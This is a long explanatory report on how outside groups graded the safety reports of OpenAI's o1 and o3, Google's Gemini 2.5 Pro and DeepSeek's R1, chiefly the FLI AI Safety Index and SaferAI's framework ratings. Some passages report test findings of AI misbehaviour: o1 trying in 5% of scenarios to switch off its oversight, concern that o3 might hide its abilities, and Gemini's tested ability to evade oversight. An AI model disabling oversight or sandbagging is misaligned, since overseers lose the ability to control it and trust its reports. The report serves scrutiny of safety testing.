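# How outsiders graded the safety reports of AI reasoning models: o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1

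## What is a reasoning-model safety report, and who grades it?

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March.

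A safety report is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. OpenAI calls it a system card, while Google calls a short one a model card and a longer one a technical report. The companies decided for themselves what to test, what to publish and when, although OpenAI and Google had made public promises about this. The outsiders who graded the reports include two non-profits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (which works on risks from advanced technology), as well as the website AI Lab Watch, academic researchers, journalists and bloggers.

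### What a safety report contains

OpenAI (2024) published its report on the finished o1 model, the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, on 5 December 2024. The report has all the usual parts and begins with refusal tests. OpenAI gave the model prompts that ask for hateful, criminal or otherwise forbidden content, and an automatic grader checked whether the answers broke company policy. OpenAI also tested whether the model refused harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). On a deliberately hard set of harmful prompts, o1 gave acceptable answers 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the older GPT-4o.

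Jailbreak tests use prompts that people have written to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. For one of these tests, the academic benchmark StrongReject, OpenAI scored the model on each prompt against only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques, which is stricter than taking a simple average. The report also covers whether the model invents facts or shows social bias.

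A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testers often run these evaluations on a version without the usual safety training, to find out what the model can do even if it would normally refuse. For cyberattacks, OpenAI used hacking exercises that require finding a hidden string of text in a vulnerable system. Given 12 attempts at each exercise, o1 solved 46% of those at high-school level and 13% of those at professional level.

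Such numbers mean little without a human baseline, the score of people, often experts, on the same test. For its next major report, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) asked 19 scientists with doctorates to find the errors in laboratory protocols. The median expert scored 42%. Among the o3 and o4-mini versions, only an o3 with web access and no refusal training scored higher.

Outside groups tested o1, including METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. The American and British government safety institutes also tested a version of o1, but OpenAI left their results out of the report.

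The last part is a risk classification based on the company's safety framework. This framework is a standing policy on which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. A threshold is the capability level or test result at which the company says it must add safeguards or hold back a model. When OpenAI assessed o1, its Preparedness Framework had four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each had levels from Low to Critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or below with safety measures in place. An internal Safety Advisory Group rated o1 Medium overall, partly because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

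OpenAI had changed the framework by the time it released o3. The new version had three categories and no longer included persuasion, and the advisory group decided that o3 did not reach High in any of them. Readers cannot tell from the two classifications whether OpenAI thought o3 was riskier than o1, because "below High" covers everything the old scale would have called Medium.

### Why reasoning models are harder to document

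A reasoning model's score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, attempts and training that testers give a model to bring out what it can do. OpenAI's report on o1 summarises an example from METR. METR first ran o1 in a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps, and o1 seemed weaker than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step. With the adapted scaffold, o1 did better than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done in the simple one, and roughly matched people who had two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, for instance because it misused the tools.

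The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model solves a given task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 72% of the time, so readers can learn very little from a reported success rate unless the report also states k. OpenAI did state it, and also used 12 attempts for o3. With those attempts, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level hacking exercises, a rise that OpenAI attributed to better use of tools and of long runs.

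Longer thinking and longer runs can raise a score further, so OpenAI described its dangerous capability results as lower bounds in both reports. That is candid, but it creates a problem for the classification, because showing that a model stays under a threshold requires an upper bound.

Web browsing can also inflate a score, because the model may find the answer to a test question instead of working it out. OpenAI calls this contamination, and for the hacking exercises it charted only results without browsing. Neither setting is simply the right one. Testing without browsing isolates the model's own ability, but the o3 that people used could browse, so testing with it is closer to what a user could obtain.

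Safety tests are run on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, which may differ from the version released. OpenAI ran its own classification tests on a "near-final" o1 and gave METR an earlier checkpoint. Its red teamers, outside experts who look for harmful behaviour in open-ended sessions, worked with various checkpoints between October and early December 2024. A report can also be unclear about which model was tested. OpenAI reported that an automatic monitor had flagged 0.17% of o1's answers as deceptive, but described the answers in that test as o1-preview's, perhaps in wording left over from the earlier card.

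Finally, the chain of thought may be hidden. OpenAI (2024) said in its September card on o1-preview and o1-mini that ChatGPT shows users a summary of the reasoning. Apollo Research did not see the full chain either when it tested o1. In test scenarios where Apollo pushed o1 hard towards a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes, the model tried in 5% of cases to switch off what it took to be its oversight. To learn why, Apollo had to prompt it for short accounts of its thinking. METR also lacked access to the full chain when it tested o3. It noticed no sign in the outputs that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that the outputs would not necessarily reveal such behaviour. Seeing the full chain would help, though OpenAI itself treats it as an open research question whether a chain of thought accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

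### The launches and their reports

OpenAI dated its o1-preview, o1 and o3 reports to the day of each launch. But it released the system card for Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes up what it finds, weeks after the product, according to Nolan and Kahn's (2025) Fortune article, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The launch date for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, and is consistent with the "late March" given by Nolan and Kahn. The date of the model's safety report comes from the report itself, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

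| Model | Developer | Launch | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, with o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | System card, same day |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | System card, same day |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Research paper without safety evaluations |
| Deep Research | OpenAI | February 2025 | System card, weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental version) | Google | 25 March 2025 | Model card on 16 April 2025, 22 days later |
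| o3, with o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | System card, same day |

In its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and further reports on dangerous capability evaluations at regular intervals.

### What the companies had promised

Critics of these reports appealed to three sets of voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The sixth is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the company's safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities as far as it is responsible to disclose them. They should also cover important limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial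 testing.

In July, "within scope" meant models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so a company that trailed its rivals owed no report. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Gemini 2.5 Pro is hard to exclude under either definition, because Google presented it as its most capable model and as the leader on common benchmarks. Nolan and Kahn judged it "almost certainly" in scope.

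Companies promised outside testing of major new models. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the commitments also do not make explicit whether outside experts will see the release version or only earlier ones. This omission matters more now than it did in 2023 because the abilities of reasoning models may change between checkpoints.

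The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which AGORA (2023), an archive of AI policy documents, dates to 30 October 2023, is addressed to any organisation that develops advanced AI. It calls for up-to-date transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases", and it lists much the same contents for them as the White House text. It has no clause about the industry frontier, but the code is guidance and the contents it lists are examples. Google was among the companies that committed to it, according to Nolan and Kahn.

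At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) deals mainly with safety frameworks, which each company was to publish before the next summit, in France. For individual models, the companies reaffirmed that they would publicly report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also promised to be open about how they assess risks and apply their thresholds, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. In those cases they should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and other outsiders take part in risk assessment. A company could keep this last promise without involving any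 outsiders, but it would almost certainly have to say that it had involved none.

None of the three texts sets a deadline for a model's report or defines a "significant" release, which left room to argue over whether a report was late. According to PauseAI, for example, Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing model card by calling the March release "experimental". The promises barely apply to DeepSeek, which did not sign the White House commitments. It is also not among the sixteen companies listed in the UK government's press release from Seoul, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, though another Chinese developer, Zhipu, is. Graders who wanted to judge R1 therefore had to use their own criteria.

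### What each grader grades

A grade may refer to how safe a model is, how well a company manages risk, or how well a document supports its claims. These grades can differ, since a harmless model may have a poor report and a careful company may publish a frank report on a dangerous model. Graders who work only from published documents can judge the report and, with more guesswork, the company. To judge the model's safety, they depend on what the developer chose to test and publish.

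Some graders rate the whole company. They often use a scorecard, which is a published rating of several companies or documents against stated criteria. The best known of these company scorecards is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, and only ten of the indicators fall under information sharing. OpenAI received a B- for information sharing, a D+ for its preparation against existential risks and a C overall, so the overall grade is a poor guide to the quality of its reports. AI Lab Watch also scored companies. Wang and colleagues took their criteria from the White House commitments, which they split into 30 yes-or-no indicators, seven of them on public reporting. In their scoring, OpenAI came first of 16 companies with 83%, and the average was 53%. Their evidence ends on 31 December 2024, so the score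 covers the o1 reports but not the later delays over Deep Research and Gemini. Yes-or-no indicators also cannot distinguish an adequate report from an excellent one, a limitation the researchers accept to keep scoring consistent.

SaferAI looks more narrowly at a company's risk management, above all its safety framework. Its ratings show whether the company has a sound plan for dangerous capabilities, but a company with a sound plan can still publish a thin report on a particular model.

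Other graders examine the evaluations in a single report. Some researchers use reporting checklists, which list what a reader needs to interpret a test, such as the model version, the elicitation and the human baseline. In a commentator review, which is less formal, a journalist, blogger or researcher reads one safety report closely without a scoring scheme. Willison (2025), a software developer, published a brief one on his blog five days after the o3 launch. He was surprised to find two models in one document and drew attention to its figures on invented facts. Stanford's transparency index falls between a company scorecard and a review, since it scores the developer but cites passages from the report as evidence. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's paragraph on the sources of o3's training data but still gives the company 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.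 This score covers only disclosure, so it doesn't show whether o3 could help someone build a weapon.

Journalists, campaigners and politicians have mostly graded launches, asking whether a report existed when the public got the model and whether the company kept its word. The newsletter Transformer, in *Google breaks its promises*, called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and observed that Google's announcement did not mention safety. British lawmakers criticized the same launch months later. In Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), a company spokesperson replied that Google was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

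## How does the AI Safety Index turn documents into grades?

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times since December 2024, most recently in July 2026. The Institute's staff choose what to measure and which companies to cover, then gather the evidence. A panel of outside experts grades the companies. On its page for the first edition, the Institute says it wants to promote transparency and help the public tell genuine safety measures from empty claims.

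### Indicators and companies

An indicator covers one aspect of a company's conduct, such as whether it tests models for dangerous capabilities or publishes its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute looks for indicators that reveal differences between companies and can be graded from public evidence. The need for public evidence excludes some important matters, such as how well a company protects its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

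Among the Index's six domains, safety reports matter most for Risk Assessment. In the July 2026 edition, five of its six indicators depend mainly on what a developer discloses about its tests:

- which dangerous capability evaluations it ran
- how it describes its elicitation
- whether it ran human uplift trials, which are experiments on how much a model helps people to cause harm
- whether outsiders tested the model before release
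- whether anyone independent reviewed the company's own tests.

The sixth covers bug bounties, the rewards a company pays to people who find flaws.

The other domains rest mostly on different sources. For Current Harms, the Future of Life Institute uses benchmark scores from outside groups such as Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and evidence on topics such as watermarking and privacy. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) explains that Institute staff considered such benchmarks a better measure of everyday risks than the companies' own evaluations. The refusal and jailbreak results in the first pages of an OpenAI system card therefore count for little. Safety Frameworks covers standing policies and uses criteria from SaferAI. Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling far more capable systems, and Governance and Accountability covers legal structure and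 whistleblowing.

None of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain grades safety reports. They include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a chatbot), takes part in voluntary reporting schemes, answers the Future of Life Institute's survey and supports safety laws. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI received a C+ for information sharing and an F for risk assessment. The Institute had found no relevant model card for xAI's flagship model, Grok 3.

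The Future of Life Institute chooses companies mainly by the strength of their models. For the July 2026 edition, it consulted the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. It also considered sustained investment and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment.

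### Evidence sheets and the survey

Staff compile the evidence into grading sheets that list what each company has done on each indicator and link to the sources. They prefer company documents to news reports, but use investigative journalism for practices that companies have not disclosed.

The Future of Life Institute supplements public documents with a survey of the companies. The first survey had 85 questions. OpenAI declined to support the project, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published. The institute lowered the transparency grade by one step for any company that did not engage. Later surveys had about 35 questions and focused on subjects that companies publish little about, such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of models. Participation is now one of the indicators, and the panel decides how much weight to give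 it. OpenAI has answered every survey after the first, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered the last two, and DeepSeek has answered none.

### From letters to a score

Seven reviewers assigned the grades in the July 2026 edition, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise. They read the evidence for a domain and give each company one letter grade for the whole domain. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may give the most weight to outside testing and another to elicitation.

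The Institute asks graders to use an absolute standard instead of ranking companies against each other. In the first edition, a C for risk assessment meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and a D meant that a company's assessments were "insufficient to gauge risk levels". To earn an A, a company needed a detailed understanding of all the risks of its systems, with outside verification.

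The Institute converts each letter grade into a number on the American college scale, where A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, B is 3.0 and so on down to 0 for F. It averages the reviewers' numbers to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Anthropic's grades from July 2026 appear at first not to add up. The company received C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which convert to:

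(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

The Future of Life Institute published a score of 2.66. The two figures differ because the Institute averages the domain scores before rounding them to letters. The July 2025 edition shows this because it includes the domain scores with decimals. Anthropic's scores were 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7, which average to the published 2.64. The corresponding letter grades average only 2.57.

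The letters give a lower figure because the Institute rounds down. OpenAI's 2.2 for risk assessment in July 2025 became a C (2.0), although it was closer to a C+ (2.3). Anthropic's six letters from July 2026 are therefore compatible with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

Rounding down can make small differences look large. For existential safety in July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 0.77 and got a D-, while OpenAI scored 0.67 and got an F, because a D- starts at 0.7.

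Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains, so even a very good safety report can do little for the overall grade on its own. If every reviewer raised a company's risk assessment grade by a full letter, say from C to B, the overall score would rise by only about 0.17 points, roughly half of one grade step.

### What the July 2025 sheet recorded

The July 2025 edition is the most relevant to the reasoning models because its risk assessment sheet covers o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 side by side. Future of Life Institute staff rated how much detail each developer gave about its tests. Low detail meant the developer said it had run evaluations but didn't name or explain them. Moderate detail meant brief explanations of specific evaluations, and high detail meant extensive explanations. The table gives the institute's entries for the three models and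 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's flagship at the time.

| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | R1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Moderate detail | Moderate detail | None | High detail |
| Cyberattacks | Moderate detail | High detail | None | High detail |
| AI research and development | Moderate to high detail | High detail | None | High detail |
| Scheming and misalignment | High detail, Apollo Research's tests only | High detail, abilities but not tendencies | None | High detail, plus tests by Apollo Research |
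| Total pages | 31.5 (with o4-mini) | 17 | 22 | 122 (with Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Pages on ordinary safety tests | 7 | 2 | None | 10.5 |
| Pages on frontier risks | 16 | 8 | None | 36 |
| Pages on outside tests | 5 | 0.5 | None | 2 |

Scheming means that a model secretly works towards goals its developer does not share. Google tested whether Gemini could evade oversight, but not whether it tended to try.

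Counting the pages on frontier risks reveals missing safety evaluations that total length can hide. DeepSeek's paper on R1 is five pages longer than Google's model card but contains nothing on safety evaluations. A large difference in the frontier-risk count also indicates how much material readers have to examine. They have 16 pages on the biological tests of Claude Opus 4, compared with about three for Gemini.

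Finer comparisons are unreliable, partly because the categories do not match. Google's eight pages on frontier risks include its tests for deceptive behaviour, while Anthropic's 36 pages leave out its 29-page alignment assessment. Anthropic also published a separate 25-page report on its safeguards. Google gave further results on stealth and situational awareness in a 45-page technical paper, which the sheet mentions but does not add to the total. The o3 and Claude documents each cover two models. There are also small inconsistencies, such as two different page ranges for Anthropic's alignment assessment.

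Length also doesn't track detail very closely. Google earned "high" for about three pages on cyberattacks, while OpenAI earned only "moderate" for about seven. This is probably because Google had already published its test suite and method elsewhere, and the sheet cites both.

Page counts also don't show whether a test was any good, because an evaluation with weak elicitation takes as much space to describe as one with strong elicitation. One reviewer complained in July 2025 that companies usually failed to explain how a test related to a particular risk. The same reviewer rated Anthropic highest but had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time". The panel evidently did not grade by length, since Anthropic scored 2.5 for risk assessment, OpenAI 2.2 and Google DeepMind 1.8, a much narrower spread than their page counts would suggest. DeepSeek scored 0, which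 means every reviewer who graded it gave it an F.

The sheet does not record when a report was published. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, but well before evidence collection ended on 24 June 2025, so in the sheet it looks the same as a report published on launch day.

### Four editions of grades

The first edition came out on 11 December 2024 and the second on 17 July 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the third on 2 December 2025. The latest appeared in July 2026. The table below shows four companies' overall grades and their grades for risk assessment, the domain closest to the safety reports.

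| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence closed | 27 November 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| **Overall** | | | | |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
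| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| **Risk assessment** | | | | |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C+ | C+ |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |

The December 2024 grades could not take o1 into account because the evidence closed eight days before OpenAI released the finished model and its system card. The Future of Life Institute sheet covers OpenAI's o1-preview, but it calls its source the "o1 System Card", which is easy to mistake for the December document. Staff noted that OpenAI had tested o1-preview for biological, cyber and persuasion risks. They gave only partial credit for the autonomy tests because these consisted mostly of normal coding tasks. By the July 2025 edition, o3 had taken o1's place in the sheet, so neither edition covered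 the December report on o1.

OpenAI's overall score rose from 1.32 to 2.10 between those editions for reasons that had almost nothing to do with its safety reports. Its risk assessment score rose only from 2.10 to 2.2, which added less than 0.02 to the overall score. Its score for transparency, a domain the Institute later renamed Information Sharing, rose from 0.88 to 3.0 and accounted for nearly half of the increase. OpenAI had lost a grade step in the first edition for ignoring the survey, and it got credit in the second for answering. Google DeepMind's risk assessment score fell from 2.10 to 1.8, even though its overall score rose from 1.55 to 1.76. A reader who saw only the overall grade would have missed this decline and thought that Google's testing had improved between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

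Changes in the indicators make comparisons over time even harder. Lobbying belonged to the transparency domain in 2024, to governance in July 2025 and to information sharing from December 2025. Between the July and December editions, Google DeepMind's governance grade rose from D to C-, while its information sharing grade fell from B to C. Reviewers had marked the company down for lobbying in July, so moving that indicator may explain part of both changes. The December edition also expanded information sharing from six indicators to ten. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute kept all 35 existing indicators and added two to Current Harms, on major incidents and military use. The last two editions are therefore the easiest to compare, although the panel changed between them, as it had between earlier editions.

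Small changes in the overall score mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C when its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, because a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company's grade there by a full letter, the overall score falls by 1/42, or about 0.024. One reviewer's changed grade could therefore account for most of OpenAI's drop. The July 2026 report gives OpenAI a C+ in one sentence of the results but a C in the tables. The C fits the 2.3 cutoff.

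Ranks can mislead for the same reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth and that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. But in December 2025, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth. The drop in xAI's score from 1.17 to 0.65 is much better evidence of a real decline than its drop in rank.

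DeepSeek's grades are the least stable of the four. The Future of Life Institute explained that in December 2025 the reviewers gave Chinese companies some credit for practices that domestic law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Seven months later the Institute still attributed DeepSeek's rating largely to Chinese regulation, but the score had more than halved. The panel may have given less credit for obeying the law, but it is hard to tell from the published material. The changes in DeepSeek's letter grade are weak evidence that the company became safer and then less safe.

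### Objections and replies

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk. Its home page has the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and a call to take action. When the December 2025 edition came out, the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants", according to The American Bazaar. The Index reflects some of the same outlook. Since December 2025 its indicators have included whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In July 2025 reviewers lowered the grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against the EU AI Act and two American state bills. Someone who thinks those bills were badly written would not count opposing them as a safety failure.

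The Institute's main answer is that it does not do the grading. It recruits academics and people from non-profits as graders to limit conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence sheets and survey responses for anyone to check. This is a good defence against the suspicion that companies influence their own grades, but a weaker one against the charge that the graders share the Institute's outlook, because the Institute chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers, and Tegmark himself invited the first panel. One member, the computer scientist David Krueger, called it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders warn of human extinction had no strategy to prevent it. He may well be right, but a panel less worried about extinction might have graded differently. The objection matters least for the factual entries on safety reports, since any reader can check in the o3 system card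 whether OpenAI reported a given test.

Another problem is that individual grades are confidential. The Institute publishes only averages and some anonymous comments, so a C might mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Confidentiality presumably lets reviewers be frank about companies that matter to their field, but it means readers can't tell how much a result depends on one person. The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the indicators as they see fit and keeping the grades consistent. It could give readers some idea of how much reviewers disagreed, without naming anyone, by publishing the range of grades in each domain.

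The Institute concedes that its method is "rather Western-centric" and may lower the scores of Chinese companies. The method rewards voluntary self-governance and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and the Institute's staff may miss documents that are not in English. Reviewers now receive a summary of Chinese regulation with the evidence, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined the panel for the December 2025 edition. These changes help reviewers interpret gaps in a company's disclosures, but reviewers still cannot see test results that the company never published.

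For anyone interested in safety reports, the most serious limitation is that the Institute does not verify companies' claims and says it "must assume official reports are truthful". The panel can see that OpenAI described a biological test of o3 and named a human baseline, but it cannot rerun the test or see what OpenAI left out. The panel also struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, so a company that tests carefully and publishes nothing may receive the same F as one that never tests.

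The Institute has tried to rely less on trust by giving credit for independent review and, in the July 2026 survey, by asking companies about their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator. Reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

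## What do SaferAI and AI Lab Watch measure?

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies on whether they have promised to manage severe risks about as carefully as airlines and nuclear plants must manage theirs. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's criteria to assess safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a website that Zach Stein-Perlman maintained until September 2025, scored companies on a wider range of safety work, including their tests of particular models.

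### SaferAI's criteria

SaferAI's staff explain the scheme most fully in a paper that first appeared in December 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, take established practices from high-risk industries and turn them into 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

- Risk identification covers how a company chooses which risks to track, whether it searches for unknown ones, and whether it works out how each risk could lead to harm.
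- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, its thresholds, and whether it will stop development if its safeguards fall short.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and checks that all of these keep working.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the company and what it tells the public.

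SaferAI wants companies to set thresholds in pairs. One is a level of capability, and the other is how good the safeguards must be once a model reaches that level. It also wants companies to explain why safeguards that good would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

SaferAI uses a checklist for each criterion and gives each company a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject and 50% if it has decent information but important gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the first scoring, and two others reviewed it. SaferAI publishes its reasoning and suggests improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion.

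### From a sentence to a score

One criterion is whether a company has defined, at least in words, its risk tolerance (the most risk it is willing to accept). Describing a scenario is enough, but the company must describe one for every type of risk.

Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its capability thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", without defining those terms. It also declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models, because it considered its thresholds for them exploratory. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 10% and OpenAI 50% on the same criterion. They gave Meta 75% because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

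This criterion makes up a third of the score for defining a tolerance, which makes up 80% of the score for setting one. That in turn makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension, which is a quarter of the total. The criterion's share of the overall score is therefore:

1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%

Meta's 75% adds about 1.75 points to its overall score, while Google DeepMind's 10% adds about 0.23. That difference of 1.5 points is larger than Meta's overall lead of 21% to 20%, so Google DeepMind could have ranked above Meta by writing a few more sentences about the outcomes it wanted to prevent.

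### The rounds of ratings

In its first round, SaferAI rated six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Chow (2024) reported the results for TIME on 2 October 2024 in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI reserved "strong" for scores above 4, according to its own post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*.

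The second round appeared on 17 July 2025, the same day as that summer's AI Safety Index. It covered twelve companies and rated none of them above "weak". The paper also scores twelve companies, all of which had published frameworks after signing the Seoul commitments.

| | October 2024 | July 2025 | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moderate (2.2 out of 5) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Weak | 33% | 33% |
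| Meta | Very weak | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Weak | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | 16% |

The paper also gives scores for each dimension. The last row below is for an imaginary company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

| | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
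| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| All best practices | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve their governance by copying one another, since banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal audits. Risk analysis looks harder to improve. Even the imaginary company scores only 28% on it, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. No company combined probability and severity in its risk tolerance. Eight of the twelve scored 0% on searching for unknown risks, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

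Small differences between these scores mean little because the paper reports some scores inconsistently. Anthropic's total is 35% in the appendix instead of 34%. On risk analysis, the main table puts OpenAI first and gives Meta 27%, but the appendix puts Meta first with 30%. OpenAI's governance score is 35% in the main table but 39% in the discussion.

### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell

SaferAI scored both Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. If the old scale converts directly to percentages, Anthropic fell from 44% (2.2 out of 5) to 35%. SaferAI had changed what it counted between the two rounds, although Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) treated them as the same analysis.

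In 2024 SaferAI considered everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers, but from 2025 only the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a system card may describe something the company did once. They also wanted to avoid favouring companies that publish more, and found that system cards varied too much in depth to score consistently.

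This change probably hurt companies that had published a lot outside their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, described in a 2022 paper how it let testers search freely for harmful behaviour, but it did not promise in its framework to keep doing so, and it scored 0% on searching for unknown risks. That part of the scheme is worth only 5% of the total, so it cannot explain a nine-point fall by itself.

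There is also some evidence that Anthropic's commitments became weaker. SaferAI rated the May 2025 version of its policy. Stelling and colleagues warn that unexplained changes are especially hard to interpret when they come close to important releases. As an example, they cite a May 2025 article in which the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic was quietly backing away from its safety commitments.

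Google DeepMind's best-documented retreat from its safety commitments came in September 2025, when it published version 3.0 of its framework. The company had committed to updating its safety arguments after further testing, but now said it "may" do so if necessary. It also removed a numerical example of how much faster AI research would have to become to cross a threshold, and it allowed comparisons with competitors' risks to justify releasing a model. These changes lowered several of its scores in the paper, but they cannot explain a fall that SaferAI had reported two months earlier.

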